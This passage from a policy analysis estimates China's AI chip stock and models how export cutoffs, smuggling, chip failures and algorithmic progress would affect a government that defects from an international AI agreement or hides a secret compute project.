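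For training, he took the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised it by half on the assumption that labs under-report, and scaled it up to all Chinese labs, which gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, that requires another 128,000 H100e. Together with the chips that serve users, this means China must have at least 558,000 H100e.

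The last step has the largest effect on the result. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million chips. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

Agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If Corvino had guessed 15% instead of 20%, his total would have been 900,000 higher, and he accepts that both counts could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, that is about 1.6 million H100s. This is consistent with Zakaria's count for chips inside China,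 which is 1.8 million, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones. If officials counted in faster 8-bit arithmetic, their figure is equivalent to only about 800,000 H100s.

The next table applies the formula to a country that starts with 2.8 million H100e and had expected that stock to grow 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, the leak is fixed at 1.36 million H100e a year, the sum of Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 and the chips smuggled in 2025.

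| Time after the cutoff | Planned stock | No leaks | One third leaks through | 1.36 million arrive each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.0 million | 2.8 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 2 years | 17.5 million | 2.8 million | 7.7 million | 5.5 million |
| 3 years | 43.8 million | 2.8 million | 16.5 million | 6.9 million |

The last two columns match in the first year, so a one-third leak rate is realistic for a country with China's chip industry and smuggling networks. They soon diverge, because a constant leak rate requires smugglers and local factories to expand 2.5-fold a year too. Smuggling grew faster than that between 2024 and 2025, but Huawei is short of memory, and Epoch AI expects it to make only about a million H100e with Chinese memory in 2028. A leak rate that starts at a third would therefore probably fall.

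All these figures count rented chips as part of the stock. If operators closed every Chinese account on the first day, China would immediately lose about a million H100e. Its compute would then fall to half the planned level in 8 months instead of 18, even with a third of the new chips leaking through.

### A defector close to automated research

Suppose a government leaves a joint project, taking models that can automate most AI research, and has 1.8 million H100e at home, about as many as China has. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. If the defector stopped serving customers, it could put about twice as much compute into its own project as OpenAI put into research and training that year.

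Its chips would be scattered, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Scattering would hamper one huge training run more than it would hamper automated research.

A cutoff would probably come too late to stop this defector. In Gan's equation, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that starts at the Automated Coder needs 21 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists if chip deliveries continue. It needs 25 months if a third of the chips leak through and 32 if none do, so the cutoff delays it by at most 11 months.

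Pooling would cancel most of that. If the government quadrupled its leading project's compute, as Berg and Ho think the United States could, then for 18 months after deliveries stopped the project would have at least as much compute as it had planned. By Gan's rule, it would finish in 16 months with no new chips.

The answer would reverse if AI researchers needed many more chips for their experiments, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies. On that view, a defector would have to be extremely close to AGI to reach it with its existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues found the evidence on this question inconclusive.

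An earlier limit on purchases would help more than a fast response. If members had stopped adding chips a year before the breach, a defector would have 40% of the compute it would otherwise have. By Gan's equation, its takeoff without deliveries would then take about 50 months instead of 32. Licence locks on the chips it took with it would help even more, but only if the defector could not bypass them.

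### A defector that needs ten times its compute

A defector further from AGI may need a much larger training run than it can manage on the day it leaves. If it starts with China's 2.8 million H100e and needs ten times as much, its target is 28 million, or 18 to 48 million across the range of Zakaria's count. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's expected 2026 production at about 23 million, less than the central figure of 28 million. If the defector's partners had kept selling to it and its compute had grown 2.5-fold a year, it would have reached its target in 30 months.

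In this case, a cutoff works in time. After 9 months, long before the planned finish, the defector has half the compute it planned to have, and if there are no leaks it never gets the chips. Even a ban on memory alone, which took 18 to 21 months to hurt Huawei, would begin to work within the 30 months.

Leaks matter more in the long run than in the short run, if they grow. With a constant one-third leak rate, the defector reaches 28 million H100e after 44 months, only 14 months late. But it would have to gain nearly 9 million H100e in the third year, by smuggling or from its own factories, which is far more than any estimate of China's domestic production or smuggling. At a steady 1.36 million a year, it would need more than 18 years to reach 28 million.

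This defector is most likely to succeed through better software, because making algorithms ten times as efficient has the same effect as having ten times the chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the defector would make the tenfold gain in 22 months, sooner than it would have got the chips. But in their model, progress would slow after the cutoff because experiments would stop growing. If each experiment kept yielding as much as before, the tenfold gain would take about seven years.

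The result also depends on whose compute must grow tenfold. If the defector's leading company needs ten times its own stock, the government might supply four times that stock by pooling chips, leaving a factor of 2.5 for better algorithms to cover. Even at the slower pace of algorithmic progress, that would take little more than a year, and less if the pooled chips also ran more experiments. A cutoff would then be almost as weak as it is against the defector close to automated research. It works reliably only against a country that needs ten times all the compute it could pool.

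### A defector with a small hidden stock

A secret project under an agreement like Plan A is cut off from new chips from the start, so it has only the chips its government hid. That stock is 500,000 H100e in the *AI 2040* scenario, though the median of its estimate is 1.5 million.

Worn-out chips change the answer only in this case. A secret project that runs for a decade cannot easily replace them, so its research slows over time. The next table repeats the earlier estimates for a project with one year of the leader's work left to do, at three chip failure rates.

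| Hidden stock and rule for research speed | No failures | Chips fail at 10% a year | Chips fail at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e, scenario's rule | 13 years | 37 years | Never |
| 500,000 H100e, Gan's rule | 6.3 years | 7.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e, scenario's rule | 6.1 years | 8.0 years | Never |
| 1.5 million H100e, Gan's rule | 3.7 years | 4.0 years | 4.9 years |

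A project never finishes if its chips fail faster than the remaining work shrinks. At the highest failure rate, a government would have to bring in about 125,000 H100e a year in secret to keep 500,000 working. That is a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China in 2025, and each delivery would give inspectors another chance to detect the project. For the larger stock under Gan's rule, though, failures add little more than a year.

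The cutoff therefore acts in time here, provided that inspectors can find the project within several years. This result is most likely to reverse if less work remains when the agreement begins. If three months of the leader's work remained instead of a year, and there were no failures, a project with 1.5 million H100e would need only 11 months by Gan's rule. A government that expected an agreement might wait to sign until its models could do most of the research.

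The agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time. Astral Codex Ten counts the steady improvement of chips and algorithms as a risk separate from hidden stocks, because training that takes a city-sized data centre today may one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. A few scattered machines would then be enough, and inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips.
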